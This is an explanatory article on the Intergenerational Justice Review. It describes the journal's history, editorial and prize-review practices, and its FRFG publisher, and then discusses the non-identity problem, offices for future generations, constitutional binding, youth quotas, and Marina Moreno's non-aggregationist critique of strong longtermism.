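# Intergenerational Justice Review: a journal on duties to future generations

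## What is the Intergenerational Justice Review, and who runs it?

The Intergenerational Justice Review (IGJR) is a peer-reviewed journal, free to read online, about what different generations owe one another. It appears twice a year in English, and most issues have a single theme. Its publisher is the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (FRFG), a think tank in Stuttgart known in German as the Stiftung für die Rechte zukünftiger Generationen (SRzG). The foundation says five people aged between 17 and 26 set up the organization in 1997. Jörg Tremmel, its founder according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), is still its managing director and also runs the journal.

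Intergenerational justice covers duties among all generations, including the dead and the unborn. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *Call for Papers Intergenerational Justice Prize 2025/26* (2025), on "gerontocracy and presentism", distinguishes comparisons between today's young and old from comparisons between people alive today and people alive later. Disputes over pension contributions are an example of the first kind, and disputes over where to bury nuclear waste, which set the living against people centuries away, are an example of the second. The journal publishes work on both.

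Presentism is the tendency of politics to favour people alive now over those who come later. Tremmel wrote in his editorial for the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Groundworks for Intergenerational Justice* (2008) that politicians preparing for re-election seldom consider the needs of future people, because future people have no vote. He wanted the journal to be a place to work out remedies.

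Longtermism and existential risk are terms from a neighbouring literature. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The IGJR devoted both its 2022 issues to existential risks.

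### History and numbering

The journal grew out of a German one, though the publisher's pages differ on how the two are related. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (FRFG) traces the IGJR to a "Journal for Intergenerational Justice" on its page *Intergenerational Justice Review*. On the IGJR website, the editors link to the Journal für Generationengerechtigkeit as a "former sister-journal" beside *Nuclear risks and long-term peacekeeping (II)* (2025). Only a few English issues had appeared by mid-2008. Issue 2/2008, priced at 10 euros, has "4th English Edition" on its cover.

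That issue was also the last without peer review. Tremmel announced that the journal would relaunch as a refereed quarterly in autumn 2008, but the first refereed issue, *Historical Injustice* (2009), came out slightly late. In it, Tremmel and his guest editor, the philosopher Lukas Meyer, promised four issues a year in English and German. The quarterly schedule did not last. By its own count, the journal published only six special issues before 2015.

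The journal worked with a British partner, the Intergenerational Foundation in London, on its 2012 issue. Antony Mason guest-edited the issue for the foundation and described how it was put together in *The Intergenerational Justice Review 2012* (Mason, 2012). Its theme was the tension between justice among contemporaries and justice towards later generations, and it included four papers, each recommended by two reviewers. From 2013 to 2016, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, funded the journal's expansion. One issue came out in 2015, on youth quotas in parliaments, and there have been two a year since 2016. The FRFG has presented the London foundation as its partner in the journal since 2015, although the imprint of the newest issue lists only the FRFG as publisher.

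Mason dates the IGJR from 2002, which includes the years when it was a foundation's magazine without peer review. The journal's present editors count regular publication from 2015. For refereed research, the relevant starting date is 2009.

The journal's volume numbers repeat, so a citation that gives the volume number of an early issue can send readers to a later one. The 2009 issue on historical injustice has "Volume 9" printed on its cover. When the regular series began in 2015, the editors restarted the numbering at volume 1, so the two 2023 issues on young carers are also volume 9, as the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Archives* show. By the same count, 2010 and 2024 share the number 10. The editors' solution, set out in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Focus and Scope*, is to cite issues from before 2015 by page alone.

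Some smaller details can also confuse readers. The journal's serial number (ISSN) changed between 2009 and 2012. Its online archive dates *The Interdependencies between Justices* (2012) to February 2016, presumably when somebody uploaded it. Even the editors' model citation, for a 2015 article by the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, has pages 40–46 in one place on the website and 4–10 in another. The year and theme of an issue identify it more reliably than the volume number.

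### Editors and board

Tremmel has doctorates in philosophy and social sciences. He is an extraordinary professor at the University of Tübingen, where he held a junior professorship for "Intergenerationally Just Policies" from 2010 to 2016. Before that, he was a research fellow at the London School of Economics. He also takes positions in the debates he edits. The University of Tübingen's *Research contributions* include a 2021 chapter in which he proposes a fourth branch of government to represent future generations.

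A team of two to four people forms around Tremmel for each issue to copy-edit, proofread and write the editorial. *Personal Carbon Footprint (Part I)* (2026) was co-edited by Jason Adolph, a master's student in international security and law at the University of Southern Denmark, and Alex Daniels, who was taking a master's degree in international relations at Edinburgh. The journal has long worked this way; the two editorial assistants on the 2009 issue were 21 and 24. Much of the routine work is done by people at the start of their careers, who then move on, while Tremmel provides continuity.

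The Intergenerational Justice Review's senior scholars sit on its *Editorial Board*, which has 51 members. They referee commissioned articles when the editors ask them to. Several are well-known philosophers of intergenerational justice: Stephen Gardiner, who works on the ethics of climate change, Axel Gosseries of Louvain, and Tim Mulgan, the author of *Future People*. Other members include the economist Bruno Frey, the aquatic ecologist Max Tilzer, and Nira Lamay-Rachlevsky, once deputy commissioner for future generations in Israel's parliament. The members' views differ, and Jan Narveson, who wrote *The Libertarian Idea*, is an unlikely ally for a foundation that wants the state to do more for future generations.

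The board list doesn't show how active the board is. The 2009 and 2026 issues describe the board in the same words, as over 50 experts from ten countries and eight disciplines. Some biographies are clearly old, including one that still lists a book as forthcoming years after it came out.

No board member is listed as a specialist in artificial intelligence. The closest to one is Franz-Josef Radermacher, who heads an institute for applied knowledge processing in Ulm and has written on the automation of cognitive work. The 2009 board list also showed him holding a university post in databases and artificial intelligence. Gotlind Ulshöfer, a theologian, studies the ethics of power in the digital age. The editors would probably have to find a referee outside the board for a manuscript that depended on how AI systems behave.

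### How a paper gets in

The Intergenerational Justice Review's author guidelines address two groups, entrants for the Intergenerational Justice Prize and writers of commissioned articles. There is little sign of the steady flow of unsolicited manuscripts that most academic journals rely on. Each year the editors pick one topic, normally for both issues. Topics have included pandemics in 2021, young carers in 2023, peacekeeping in 2024 and nuclear risks in 2025.

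The prize is an essay competition. For the 2025/26 round, the board of directors of the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations and the foundation's "ambassadors", up to ten volunteers no older than 35, chose the topics. Staff then recruited a jury for each topic and drew up the call for papers with the jurors. For the first time there were two competitions, one on gerontocracy and presentism and the other on the personal carbon footprint. For the second, the foundation's *Call for Papers Intergenerational Justice Prize 2025/26* (2025) asked for 5,000 to 8,000 words in English or German, with "concrete proposals for reform", by 31 December 2025. It offered 5,000 euros in total and "potential publication" in a peer-reviewed journal. After the deadline, staff check the entries against formal criteria and the jurors judge them.

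According to the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *Intergenerational Justice Prize* page, two papers on the carbon footprint shared first place and won 2,000 euros each. Adumaro Amabogha and Thomas Aneni wrote one, about Nigeria, and Masako Ichihara wrote the other, about climate litigation. Those two papers are the only research articles in issue 1/2026 of the journal. A paper by Hochung Cho and Jieun Jung on the carbon footprint of using AI won second prize, worth 1,000 euros. In the competition on gerontocracy, six papers tied for first place and won 1,000 euros each. The Apfelbaum Foundation, a private donor, paid for the prizes in both competitions.

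Research articles go through double-blind review, in which the referee and the author do not know each other's identity. The managing editors choose referees for commissioned articles to suit each issue's theme. An independent selection committee reads prize entries blind. A referee decides whether a paper is good enough to print and can send it back for revision, whereas the committee ranks entries against each other, so the standard for winning depends on how strong the other entries are.

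The jury is also less separate from the journal than the word "independent" suggests. Bidadanure and Meyer both sit on the journal's board, and each served on a 2025/26 jury. Bidadanure had earlier published in the 2012 issue, won an FRFG prize for a paper on youth quotas, and written on the same subject for the 2015 issue. Some overlap of authors, judges and advisers is hard to avoid in a field this small, and blind reading is less effective when jurors may recognise an argument they have heard at a conference.

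Book reviews skip peer review altogether; the editors alone decide on them. Authors pay no fee to submit or to publish.

### An advocacy foundation as publisher

The FRFG calls itself a "Do-Tank" as well as a think tank, and it runs campaigns. In October 2025 its members performed a play in historical costumes outside the German parliament to protest against the pension privileges of MPs. A petition on the same subject had gathered about 175,000 signatures. The foundation has also published positions on government debt, nuclear waste and compulsory service. Donations pay for most of its work.

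A publisher with a cause to promote can bias a journal when choosing the questions or when judging the answers, and blind review guards only against bias in the judging. The foundation's own people choose the prize topics. Even an excellent paper might fit a call for concrete reforms badly if it concludes that people alive today owe little to future generations, or that the proposed reforms would not work.

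The judging of research articles is less worrying. Most of the known jurors are university academics with no evident interest in the FRFG's campaigns. Michael Bilharz, a juror in the carbon footprint competition, is responsible for the emissions calculator of Germany's environment agency. Amabogha and Aneni shared first prize even though they named that calculator among several whose results often disagree substantially.

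The journal's review process is weakest for work by insiders. Ayesha Zafar, a project manager at the FRFG, wrote the opening article of issue 1/2025, on nuclear escalation in Ukraine. Referees can read such a paper without its author's name on it, but the permanent editor is also the managing director of the office where she worked. Tremmel himself was one of the eight reviewers for the 2012 issue. Book reviews are not read blind at all. In issue 1/2026, Ben Jagasia, an FRFG ambassador, reviewed a book by the economist Marcel Fratzscher and called it a "must-read" for anyone seeking arguments for a new contract between generations. Fratzscher wants civil servants in the statutory pension system and a period of social service for older people, and the FRFG has campaigned for much the same. Jagasia did doubt that politicians would dare to impose the service, so the review is not purely promotional,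 but his FRFG role is relevant to judging it.

However, the publisher includes a disclaimer, which in 2009 stated that contributions "do not necessarily reflect" the opinions of the foundation's members or organs. The 2026 version is firmer, stating that they do not reflect the foundation's opinions. This is fair warning against quoting an article as FRFG policy, but it doesn't change who chooses the themes. The research articles deserve as much trust as those in other small refereed journals. The editorials and book reviews are closer to the foundation's own views.

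### Standing

The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2024) describes the IGJR as the only English-language journal devoted exclusively to intergenerational justice. Philosophers who work on future people can also publish in general journals of ethics and political theory, where the competition is stiffer. The Directory of Open Access Journals indexes the IGJR, and the Social Science Open Access Repository holds its individual articles. The German National Library archives the issues, and the University Library of Tübingen hosts the website. Each article has a permanent digital identifier. The editors give no impact factor or other citation figure in their account of the journal's indexing, so these listings are evidence that people can find the articles but not of how many scholars use them.

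The journal's terms of reuse are slightly inconsistent. On the website, the articles are under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone adapt them with credit to the author. The notice on the inside page of the 2026 issue still permits only accurate quotation, with a request for a sample of the citation, and reserves all other rights. Its wording is almost identical to that in the 2009 issue.

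Issues used to come out well after their cover dates. Issue 1/2022 appeared in March 2023, the date on its *Editorial* (Tremmel, Rutsche and Beer, 2023), so the publication date is the better guide to who made an argument first. The delay has since almost disappeared. Issue 2/2025, *Nuclear risks and long-term peacekeeping (II)* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2026), went online on 6 January 2026. The first issue of volume 12, on the personal carbon footprint, followed on 20 July, according to the journal's feed (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2026).

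## What has it published on duties to future people and long-term policy?

The IGJR has published 28 issues since it introduced peer review in 2009. Judging by the themes in its archive, it has given roughly equal space to people alive today and people who come later.

| Main concern | Themes |
|---|---|
| The young and other living generations (11 issues) | Pressure on the young (2009), children's rights and the vote (2009), youth quotas (2015), youth turnout (2016), parties and trade unions (2018, 2019), housing (2020), inheritance (2020), the pandemic's effect on the young (2021), young carers (two in 2023) |
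| Later generations (13 issues) | Climate change (2009), legal protection (2010), constitutions (2016, 2017), the non-identity problem (2019), preventing pandemics (2021), existential risks (two in 2022), peacekeeping (two in 2024), nuclear risks (two in 2025), personal carbon footprint (2026) |
| Both, or the past (4 issues) | Historical injustice (2009), links between kinds of justice (2012), measuring intergenerational justice (2017, 2018) |

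The journal's emphasis has shifted from living generations to later ones. Of the eleven issues from 2015 to 2020, six were about living generations and three about later ones. Of the eleven since 2021, three were about living generations and eight about later ones. This sorting is rough, since climate change also harms today's children.

### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, casts doubt on an assumption behind most work on future generations, that people alive now can wrong people who don't yet exist. The journal's main treatment of the problem is *The scope of the non-identity problem* (2019), which contains two refereed articles and six short opinion pieces that did not go through regular peer review.

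In one of the refereed articles, the political scientist Jasmina Nedevska gives an example in which people alive today, Generation One, choose high emissions over low ones. They become richer, but in a later century a natural disaster leaves Generation Five with lives only just worth living. Surely Generation One did something wrong.

But if Generation One had chosen low emissions, Generation Five would never have existed, so that choice would not have spared them the disaster. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived a month later would have been somebody else. In a low-emissions economy, people would have worked in different jobs and towns, met different partners, and had children at different times. After a few generations, the whole population would have consisted of other people.

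Nedevska adapts the philosopher David Boonin's version of the argument, which has five premises:

1. High emissions do not make the people of Generation Five worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. High emissions harm nobody outside Generation Five.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
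5. An act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong.

It follows that choosing high emissions was not wrong. Premise 3 is only a stipulation to keep the focus on future people, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other four premises.

Nedevska thinks the problem is harder in climate ethics than in decisions about having children, where it was first raised. Parfit's best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting until she could give a child a better start. A parent's special duties might explain what is wrong with her choice, but nobody alive today will deal with Generation Five. Climate policy also changes how many people will exist, and it is the joint result of countless acts, each of which may make no difference alone.

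She also argues that courts may have to face the problem. In *California v. BP* (2018), Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies to make them pay for sea walls. Judge William Alsup ruled that his court had no jurisdiction over the out-of-state companies, partly because the cities had not claimed that the sea would have stayed lower if any one company had produced less. Nedevska grants that this difficulty concerned collective action rather than identity. But she argues that a judge who defines harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been could also reject a claim on behalf of distant generations. Her warning is reasonable, but one ruling on a different problem is weak evidence for it.

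Tremmel's opinion piece argues that climate policy's influence on who is born is too slight to count. He imagines a child born in 2020 whose existence depended on a coal mine that stayed open, a volcanic eruption in 1815 that changed the next year's weather, and a roof tile that killed a Roman soldier. With so many causes, he says, any single one is insignificant. Similarly, a judge who sentences a man for burning a car doesn't list oxygen among the causes of the fire.

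The philosopher Thomas Bontly argues against this in the other refereed article. Every object with mass pulls on every other, but a large, nearby object still pulls strongly however many others there are. He proposes asking instead how much difference one policy makes compared with a specific alternative. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would have meant cutting emissions by 45% by 2030 and to net zero by 2050. Compared with no further action, that would have changed prices, careers, migration and political unrest, which would have changed when children were conceived almost everywhere.

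Bontly has the stronger argument. The first premise requires only that Generation Five would not have existed under the other policy, and this can be true whether or not a judge would call the policy a cause of their existence. In another opinion piece, the philosopher Jonas Harney adds that everything that happened before the choice is the same under both options, so it cannot reduce the difference between them. Judge Alsup's ruling also weakens Tremmel's appeal to legal practice, since it applied the sort of "but for" test that Tremmel considers alien to the law. Tremmel's suggestion that both sides may be right within their own paradigms does not answer the argument from the five premises. The journal deserves credit for publishing a refereed article that rejects its permanent editor's argument.

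**Bontly's own solution is to redefine harm.** He imagines a traveller with two enemies. One poisons his can of spare water. The other, unaware of the poison, drills a hole in the can, and the traveller dies of thirst. The driller plainly harmed him, although the poison would have killed him anyway. So harming someone can't require leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

On Bontly's account, doing *x* rather than *x\** harms a person if and only if two conditions hold:

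- there are events *e* and *e\** such that doing *x* rather than *x\** causes *e* rather than *e\**; and
- *e* is worse for that person than *e\** would have been.

If carrying on with fossil fuels leads to 4°C of warming and cutting emissions leads to 1.5°C, then carrying on causes the greater warming. This is worse for the people who live through it, so carrying on harms them. Bontly holds that nobody is better off existing than never existing, so bringing people into existence does not benefit them and does not cancel the harm.

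This addresses the puzzle directly, but the second condition is open to objection. It depends on how people would have fared under 1.5°C of warming, yet those people would not have existed if the world had cut emissions. The comparison makes sense only if we imagine the same people in a cooler world, and no available policy would have produced that world. Bontly says his claims need further defence, and the second condition needs it most.

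Charlotte Unruh, then a doctoral student in philosophy, points out that a theory of harm would not be enough anyway. Suppose a community turns down a policy that would require little sacrifice and greatly improve life centuries later. The people born afterwards have decent lives and would not have existed under the better policy, so nobody seems to have missed a benefit. Bontly's definition can explain what went wrong, but only by counting the failure to improve life as a harm. Many people think harming people is morally different from failing to benefit them.

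Jonathan Hoffmann, a political theorist who co-edited the issue, argues that people can be wronged without being made worse off. He adapts John Rawls's thought experiment so that people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are or which generation they belong to. They would regard future people as citizens of a certain type, with a right to normal functioning, rather than as particular individuals. A society that leaves Generation Five without normal functioning wrongs them, whoever they turn out to be. Hoffmann's approach also avoids adding up everyone's wellbeing, which can lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Bontly borrows the philosopher John Broome's objection to theories of this kind, that Generation Five can hardly have had a right to a better world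 when nobody could have given them one.

The philosopher Ramon Das avoids the puzzle by using a different comparison. He argues that we can judge whether French colonialism harmed a man in Haiti today by asking how the man would have fared if a French family had adopted him at birth. We need not imagine history without colonialism, in which he would not exist. Das admits that this works badly for slavery in the United States, where it is far from clear that a black child would do better in a white family. It also offers little help with Generation Five if the disaster strikes everyone, because there is then no luckier group to compare them with.

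Michael Rose, the other guest editor and a political scientist, thinks the non-identity problem matters little. His thesis supervisors called his three pages on it "completely unnecessary", and he has come to sympathise with them. He argues that the problem gives no guidance on what to do, because it would justify anything people do now on the grounds that later people would owe their existence to it. He adds that politics deals with the general interests of citizens, which parliaments weigh, rather than with particular individuals, and that one can attribute such interests to future citizens without knowing who they will be.

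Rose is right about political practice, but this sets the puzzle aside without solving it. Most philosophers who discuss the problem think the conclusion is false and want to know which premise is wrong. If governments should protect future citizens whoever they are, then a policy can be wrong without wronging any particular person, and the fifth premise is false. Rose's position requires an argument for that, but his piece does not give one.

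### Offices for future generations

The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Ways to Legally Implement Intergenerational Justice* (2010) focused on legal protection. One refereed article, by legal researcher Sébastien Jodoin, proposed a new international crime for serious violations of social rights or environmental law. The victims would be living members of groups, which avoids the need to prove harm to people not yet born.

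The other was about which institutions protect future people best. Göpel and Arhelger (2010), in *How to Protect Future Generations' Rights in European Governance*, compared bodies in six countries. Both worked for the World Future Council, a foundation in Hamburg. They wanted such a body to be independent, have real powers, report openly under a clear mandate and have democratic legitimacy. They also wanted it to be able to obtain information and be open to experts and the public.

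Hungary's parliamentary commissioner for future generations did best because it was the only one with legally binding powers. Israel's commissioner, who served from 2001 to 2006, could delay bills by asking for time to comment. This amounted to a veto when parliament was short of time, though using it risked losing the deputies' goodwill. The Israeli post covered twelve policy areas, while the Hungarian one covered only the environment, so Göpel and Arhelger recommended a European Guardian for Future Generations with a broad mandate rather than a copy of the Hungarian office.

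Their comparison covers legal powers much better than results. Éva Tóth Ambrusné's article on the Hungarian commissioner has more on results, but she worked for him as a legal adviser and the article was not peer-reviewed. From mid-2008 to the end of 2009, the office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations, completed 97 and found improprieties in 26 cases. The commissioner could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission, and could ask for official decisions to be suspended if they threatened irreversible damage. His recommendations were not binding, so he often turned to the press.

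He had some successes. A Budapest district dropped a plan for denser building, and he won state funding for collections of crop seeds. But the village of Páty rejected his objections to a golf course, a hotel and up to 1,600 homes, and he failed to stop a power plant beside a World Heritage site. The government also withheld documents he needed for his legal role in preparing Hungary's positions in the EU. Most of the cases Tóth Ambrusné described were planning or pollution disputes in which people already alive had plenty of their own reasons to object, so they are weak evidence of how the office would have fared when those people stood to gain at the expense of future generations.

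The separate office that Göpel and Arhelger had rated the most independent lost its separate standing within about two years of that rating. *Overcoming Presentism* (Tremmel and Winzer, 2026) dates it from 2008 to 2011. Its successor is a deputy to Hungary's general human rights commissioner. In December 2022, parliament re-elected Gyula Bándi as deputy for another six years, at the commissioner's proposal (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). That same year, an international review downgraded the commissioner's institution for a lack of independence (Amnesty International Hungary, *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights*, 2025). The deputy's work has continued, and Krajnyák, in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2023), still credits the Hungarian model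 with an outstanding role at home and abroad.

Tremmel's proposed fourth branch of government would have less power. He described it in *Updating Democracy for Future Generations*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council rather than the journal. An unelected office could introduce bills in parliament, but could not delay or veto anyone else's. Tremmel wants the office to be unelected because candidates would otherwise have to court the same short-sighted voters as other politicians. He opposes giving it a veto because unelected officials who block laws are hard to defend in a democracy, and because more vetoes mean more gridlock.

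Göpel and Arhelger admired the Hungarian office for the kind of power that Tremmel gives up. His version is easier to justify, but it leaves every decision with the politicians whose short-sightedness is supposed to be the problem. He expects most of the office's bills to die in committee and hopes that a few will win support from the press and far-sighted members of parliament. That might be enough where parliament has simply overlooked a problem, but it's much less promising where voters would have to pay now for benefits they won't live to see.

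Tremmel and Winzer make a similar complaint about the EU. In March 2026 the European Commission published its first strategy on intergenerational fairness, under a commissioner whose title includes the subject. A panel of 150 randomly chosen citizens had asked for an independent council, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Tremmel and Winzer object that urging institutions to correct their own bias towards the present will not work. Göpel and Arhelger had warned in 2010 against adding future generations to an existing commissioner's portfolio, because the conflict between short-term and long-term interests would then continue inside that office.

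### May one generation bind the next?

Putting an office for future generations into the constitution would protect it from a temporary majority, but it would also commit later generations to an arrangement they never chose. The journal devoted two issues to this conflict, in 2016 and 2017, under the title *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*. In the 2016 issue, Shai Agmon examined Thomas Jefferson's model. Jefferson thought that laws should lapse with the generation that made them. In the 2017 issue, articles by Richard Albert and Konstantin Chatziathanasiou liken constitutions to handcuffs and chains.

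Constitutions are written in the name of "the people", but those people change from one century to the next. Tremmel (2017), in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, concludes that everyone who lives under a constitution should be able to influence it. A right to amend it partly achieves this, but if amendment requires a large majority, a minority of living people can keep earlier generations' rules in force. In his essay on the fourth branch, Tremmel accepts that the office he proposes is legitimate only as long as the law can also take away its status. This is consistent, but it leaves the office exposed to what happened in Hungary.

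### Youth quotas

In the 2015 issue, Bidadanure's *Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes* defended youth quotas, which reserve a share of parliamentary seats for the young. She argued that young members would make fair policies towards the young more likely, which she calls substantive representation. Their presence would also show that young people are the political equals of everybody else, which is symbolic representation. Both arguments concern justice between generations that are alive at the same time.

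In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Youth Quotas*, Ivo Wallimann-Helmer raises the strongest objection, which is that youth quotas cannot secure long-term policy for the unborn. He accepts that quotas can be justified, because ageing societies tend to push the concerns of the young aside, but he thinks that at most they make decisions with long-term effects more legitimate. He is surely right that a 25-year-old member has no mandate from people who will live in 2200, and faces re-election like any other member. This does little to weaken Bidadanure's case, which rests on fairness to the young people of today, but it does count against presenting youth quotas as a remedy for presentism.

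Lowering the minimum age for candidates may be a simpler way than quotas to get young people into parliament. *Not Too Young to Run?*, a prize-winning article from 2018, looked at the gap between the voting age and the minimum age for candidates. Using data from 144 countries, it found that parliaments have more young members where the minimum age for candidates is lower.

### Measuring solidarity between generations

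In the first issue of 2018, Jamie McQuilkin proposed an index of how far countries act in the interests of later generations. It uses national statistics and has nine indicators, three in each of three dimensions:

- **Environmental:** the rate of forest degradation, the share of low-carbon energy in consumption, and the carbon footprint.
- **Economic:** adjusted net savings (national saving after allowing for things like the depletion of natural resources), the current account balance, and wealth inequality.
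- **Social:** the number of pupils per teacher in primary schools, the fertility rate, and child mortality adjusted for national income.

The index's indicators measure present conduct. A poor country can do well on child mortality if fewer children die there than its income would suggest, so a good score does not predict that future people will live well. The index also cannot show whether the world as a whole is treating future generations fairly. Not every country can do well on the current account indicator at once, because a surplus in one country requires a deficit elsewhere. Statistics of this kind also leave out dangers such as nuclear war, which might not show up in the figures until it was too late.

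Any single score also depends on contestable value judgements. Combining nine indicators requires deciding, for example, how much forest loss smaller school classes can offset. The fertility rate is particularly awkward because more children mean more people to pay for future pensions but also more emissions. McQuilkin sets out his premises, definitions and data sources, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with him. A country's results on the separate indicators are probably more useful than its overall rank.

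Other articles in the issue measured transfers between living generations. *The Broken Generational Contract in Europe* compared what societies invest in their children with what they will later expect them to pay for the old. In most of the 16 EU countries it covered, the investment was far too low. Paul Kershaw's study of Canada also considered the circumstances each generation inherited. He compared the living standards of today's old and young with those of the same age groups four decades earlier, and called for policy changes in favour of the young. These studies can draw on actual taxes and benefits, but no such data exist for people who will live a century from now. The EU's 2026 strategy does include plans for its own Intergenerational Fairness Index to track long-term trends.

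## How does it treat longtermism?

The IGJR's main discussion of longtermism is Moreno's *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (2022). Marina Moreno, then a doctoral student at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, argues that the strongest form of longtermism depends on adding up the interests of separate people, and that we have good reasons not to do so. The journal's editors noted in their editorial for *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) that her argument was unusual in their field. Most writers on intergenerational justice complain that we think too little about the future, whereas Moreno worries about people who neglect the present.

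Her target is strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important moral feature of what we do now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave it its best-known defence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in the far future matter as much as similar people alive today.
2. There may be vastly more of them.
3. The moral importance of separate people adds up.
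4. So the far future matters far more than the present, and we should give it priority.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that if humanity never leaves the Earth, there will be about 100 trillion future people. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, put this at 10,000 for every person alive today. Parfit had earlier compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would prevent all later generations from existing.

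Moreno rejects the third step. To show why it matters, she describes a donor who can pay for either malaria nets or research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human interests. Malaria today will make little difference to people thousands of years from now, but unaligned AI could wipe out humanity or set it permanently on a terrible course. A strong longtermist has to recommend alignment research, even though people will die of malaria within a year if nobody buys the nets.

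The example assumes that an AI catastrophe might come too late to affect anyone now alive. The sooner one could happen, the less the donor has to choose between helping people alive today and helping future generations, because both would need protection from it.

### Five people or one

Moreno's alternative starts from a case that the philosopher John Taurek published in 1977. Six people will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek asked for whom that would be better. It is better for each of the five and worse for David. Nobody suffers five deaths, so the loss of the five is not worse for anyone than David's death is for him.

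Moreno calls the resulting view "strong non-aggregationism". It still offers guidance on what to do with the drug. She adopts the philosopher Weyma Lübbe's proposal to give all six people the highest equal chance of survival. A coin toss between David and the five does this by giving each person a 50% chance.

Moreno finds some support for this in medical practice. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, gives patients who need several organs the same chance as patients who need one, although it could save more people by favouring those who need one. Under Germany's triage law, two patients who each need a ventilator for a week do not take precedence over one who needs it for two weeks. These rules show that health systems don't always maximise the number of survivors. But a lawmaker could support them to protect disabled patients from discrimination and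 still believe that two deaths are worse than one.

Moreno gives three answers to the objection that 10,000 fatal car accidents must be worse than one. On her view, it is better to save more people whenever this takes nothing from anyone else, so saving David and the five is better than saving the five alone. How much each person stands to lose also matters. If the five only had broken hands, David should get the drug, or at least better odds. Finally, she suggests that many catastrophes seem so bad because each victim suffers so much.

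Her other answer is that people can agree to save the greater number out of self-interest. Suppose the six choose a rule before they know who will need the whole supply, and each is equally likely to be that person. A rule of saving the five gives everyone a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss. All six can therefore prefer saving the five without believing that five deaths are worse than one.

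This justifies much public policy, including road safety, because drivers don't know which of them will crash. But it doesn't apply once people know which group they are in. If a village and a city both need the only rescue team, and everyone knows where they live, Moreno's view seems to require a coin toss. She admits that large catastrophes remain a challenge for her view. She doesn't think they refute it, but many readers will.

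Moreno thinks the agreement can't be extended to future generations either. People alive today know that they are alive now, so a rule that favours the greater number across all of time was never in their interest. To include the unborn, we would have to suppose that each of them was equally likely to be born at any point in the future, which she considers metaphysically doubtful.

A longtermist might reply that a fair person would choose as if they didn't know which century they lived in. Moreno says this assumes what it is meant to prove, because she thinks fairness means giving equal chances to the people actually involved. She is right that an imaginary agreement can't settle the matter by itself. But anyone who thinks it unfair for the living to benefit from being born first has little reason to accept her definition of fairness.

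### Strong claims, small chances

Moreno holds that if we reject aggregation, we should look for the individuals with the strongest claims to help, who are those with the most to gain and those who are worst off. If most people who will ever live are still to come, the worst life anyone ever lives is probably still to come as well. The number of future people matters here only as evidence of where the strongest claims are. So far, someone who rejects aggregation also seems to have reason to focus on the far future.

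For Moreno, a person's claim to help is weaker when the help is unlikely to succeed. He compares lowering A's risk of death by 0.00001 with certainly saving B from paraplegia. A has more at stake, but B has the stronger claim, because we can almost certainly do nothing for A. Our chance of helping any particular person in the far future is also tiny, so each of their claims is weak. If claims can be added together, however, 100 trillion very weak ones can still make a large total.

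Moreno then asks whether to judge an action before the fact (*ex ante*), by each person's prospects, or after the fact (*ex post*), by who actually gained. She compares two ways of helping 1,000 people. In one, they are all on the same ship, and you can lower its risk of sinking by 0.001. In the other, they all have a deadly disease, and a medicine lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.001, independently of the others.

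| | Ship | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in each person's chance of survival | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected number of lives saved | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of saving at least one person | 0.001 | about 0.63 |

The last figure for the disease is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The two actions are equally good for everyone beforehand, but afterwards the medicine will probably have saved somebody, while helping the ship will almost certainly have made no difference. Moreno thinks this is a reason to prefer the medicine.

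She believes that most efforts to shape the far future would help either all future people or none of them. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and a misaligned superintelligent AI would affect them all together. A larger future population therefore doesn't improve the odds of helping at least one person.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a donation could either save a patient with a probability of 0.9 or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 100 trillion future people, the second option saves 100 million lives in expectation. But each future person's chance of benefiting is one in a million, as is the chance that anybody benefits, so Moreno would help the patient. If those 100 trillion chances were independent, the donation would almost certainly help someone, and she would have a reason to help future people instead.

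Moreno's conclusion depends on how much the donation lowers the risk of extinction, as well as on the fact that everyone shares that risk. If the donation cut the risk by half, the fact that everyone's fate was linked would no longer matter much. Moreno accepts this, and says non-aggregationists can support work on extinction risks when it is likely enough to succeed. But she doesn't estimate how likely alignment research is to succeed, and the odds may differ between one donor and a large government.

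Greaves and MacAskill have a related reply to people who distrust tiny chances of enormous gains. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, they argue that ignoring such chances also has implausible consequences, and that the chances may not be so small. The second point is more serious for Moreno, because she doesn't generally object to acting on moderate probabilities.

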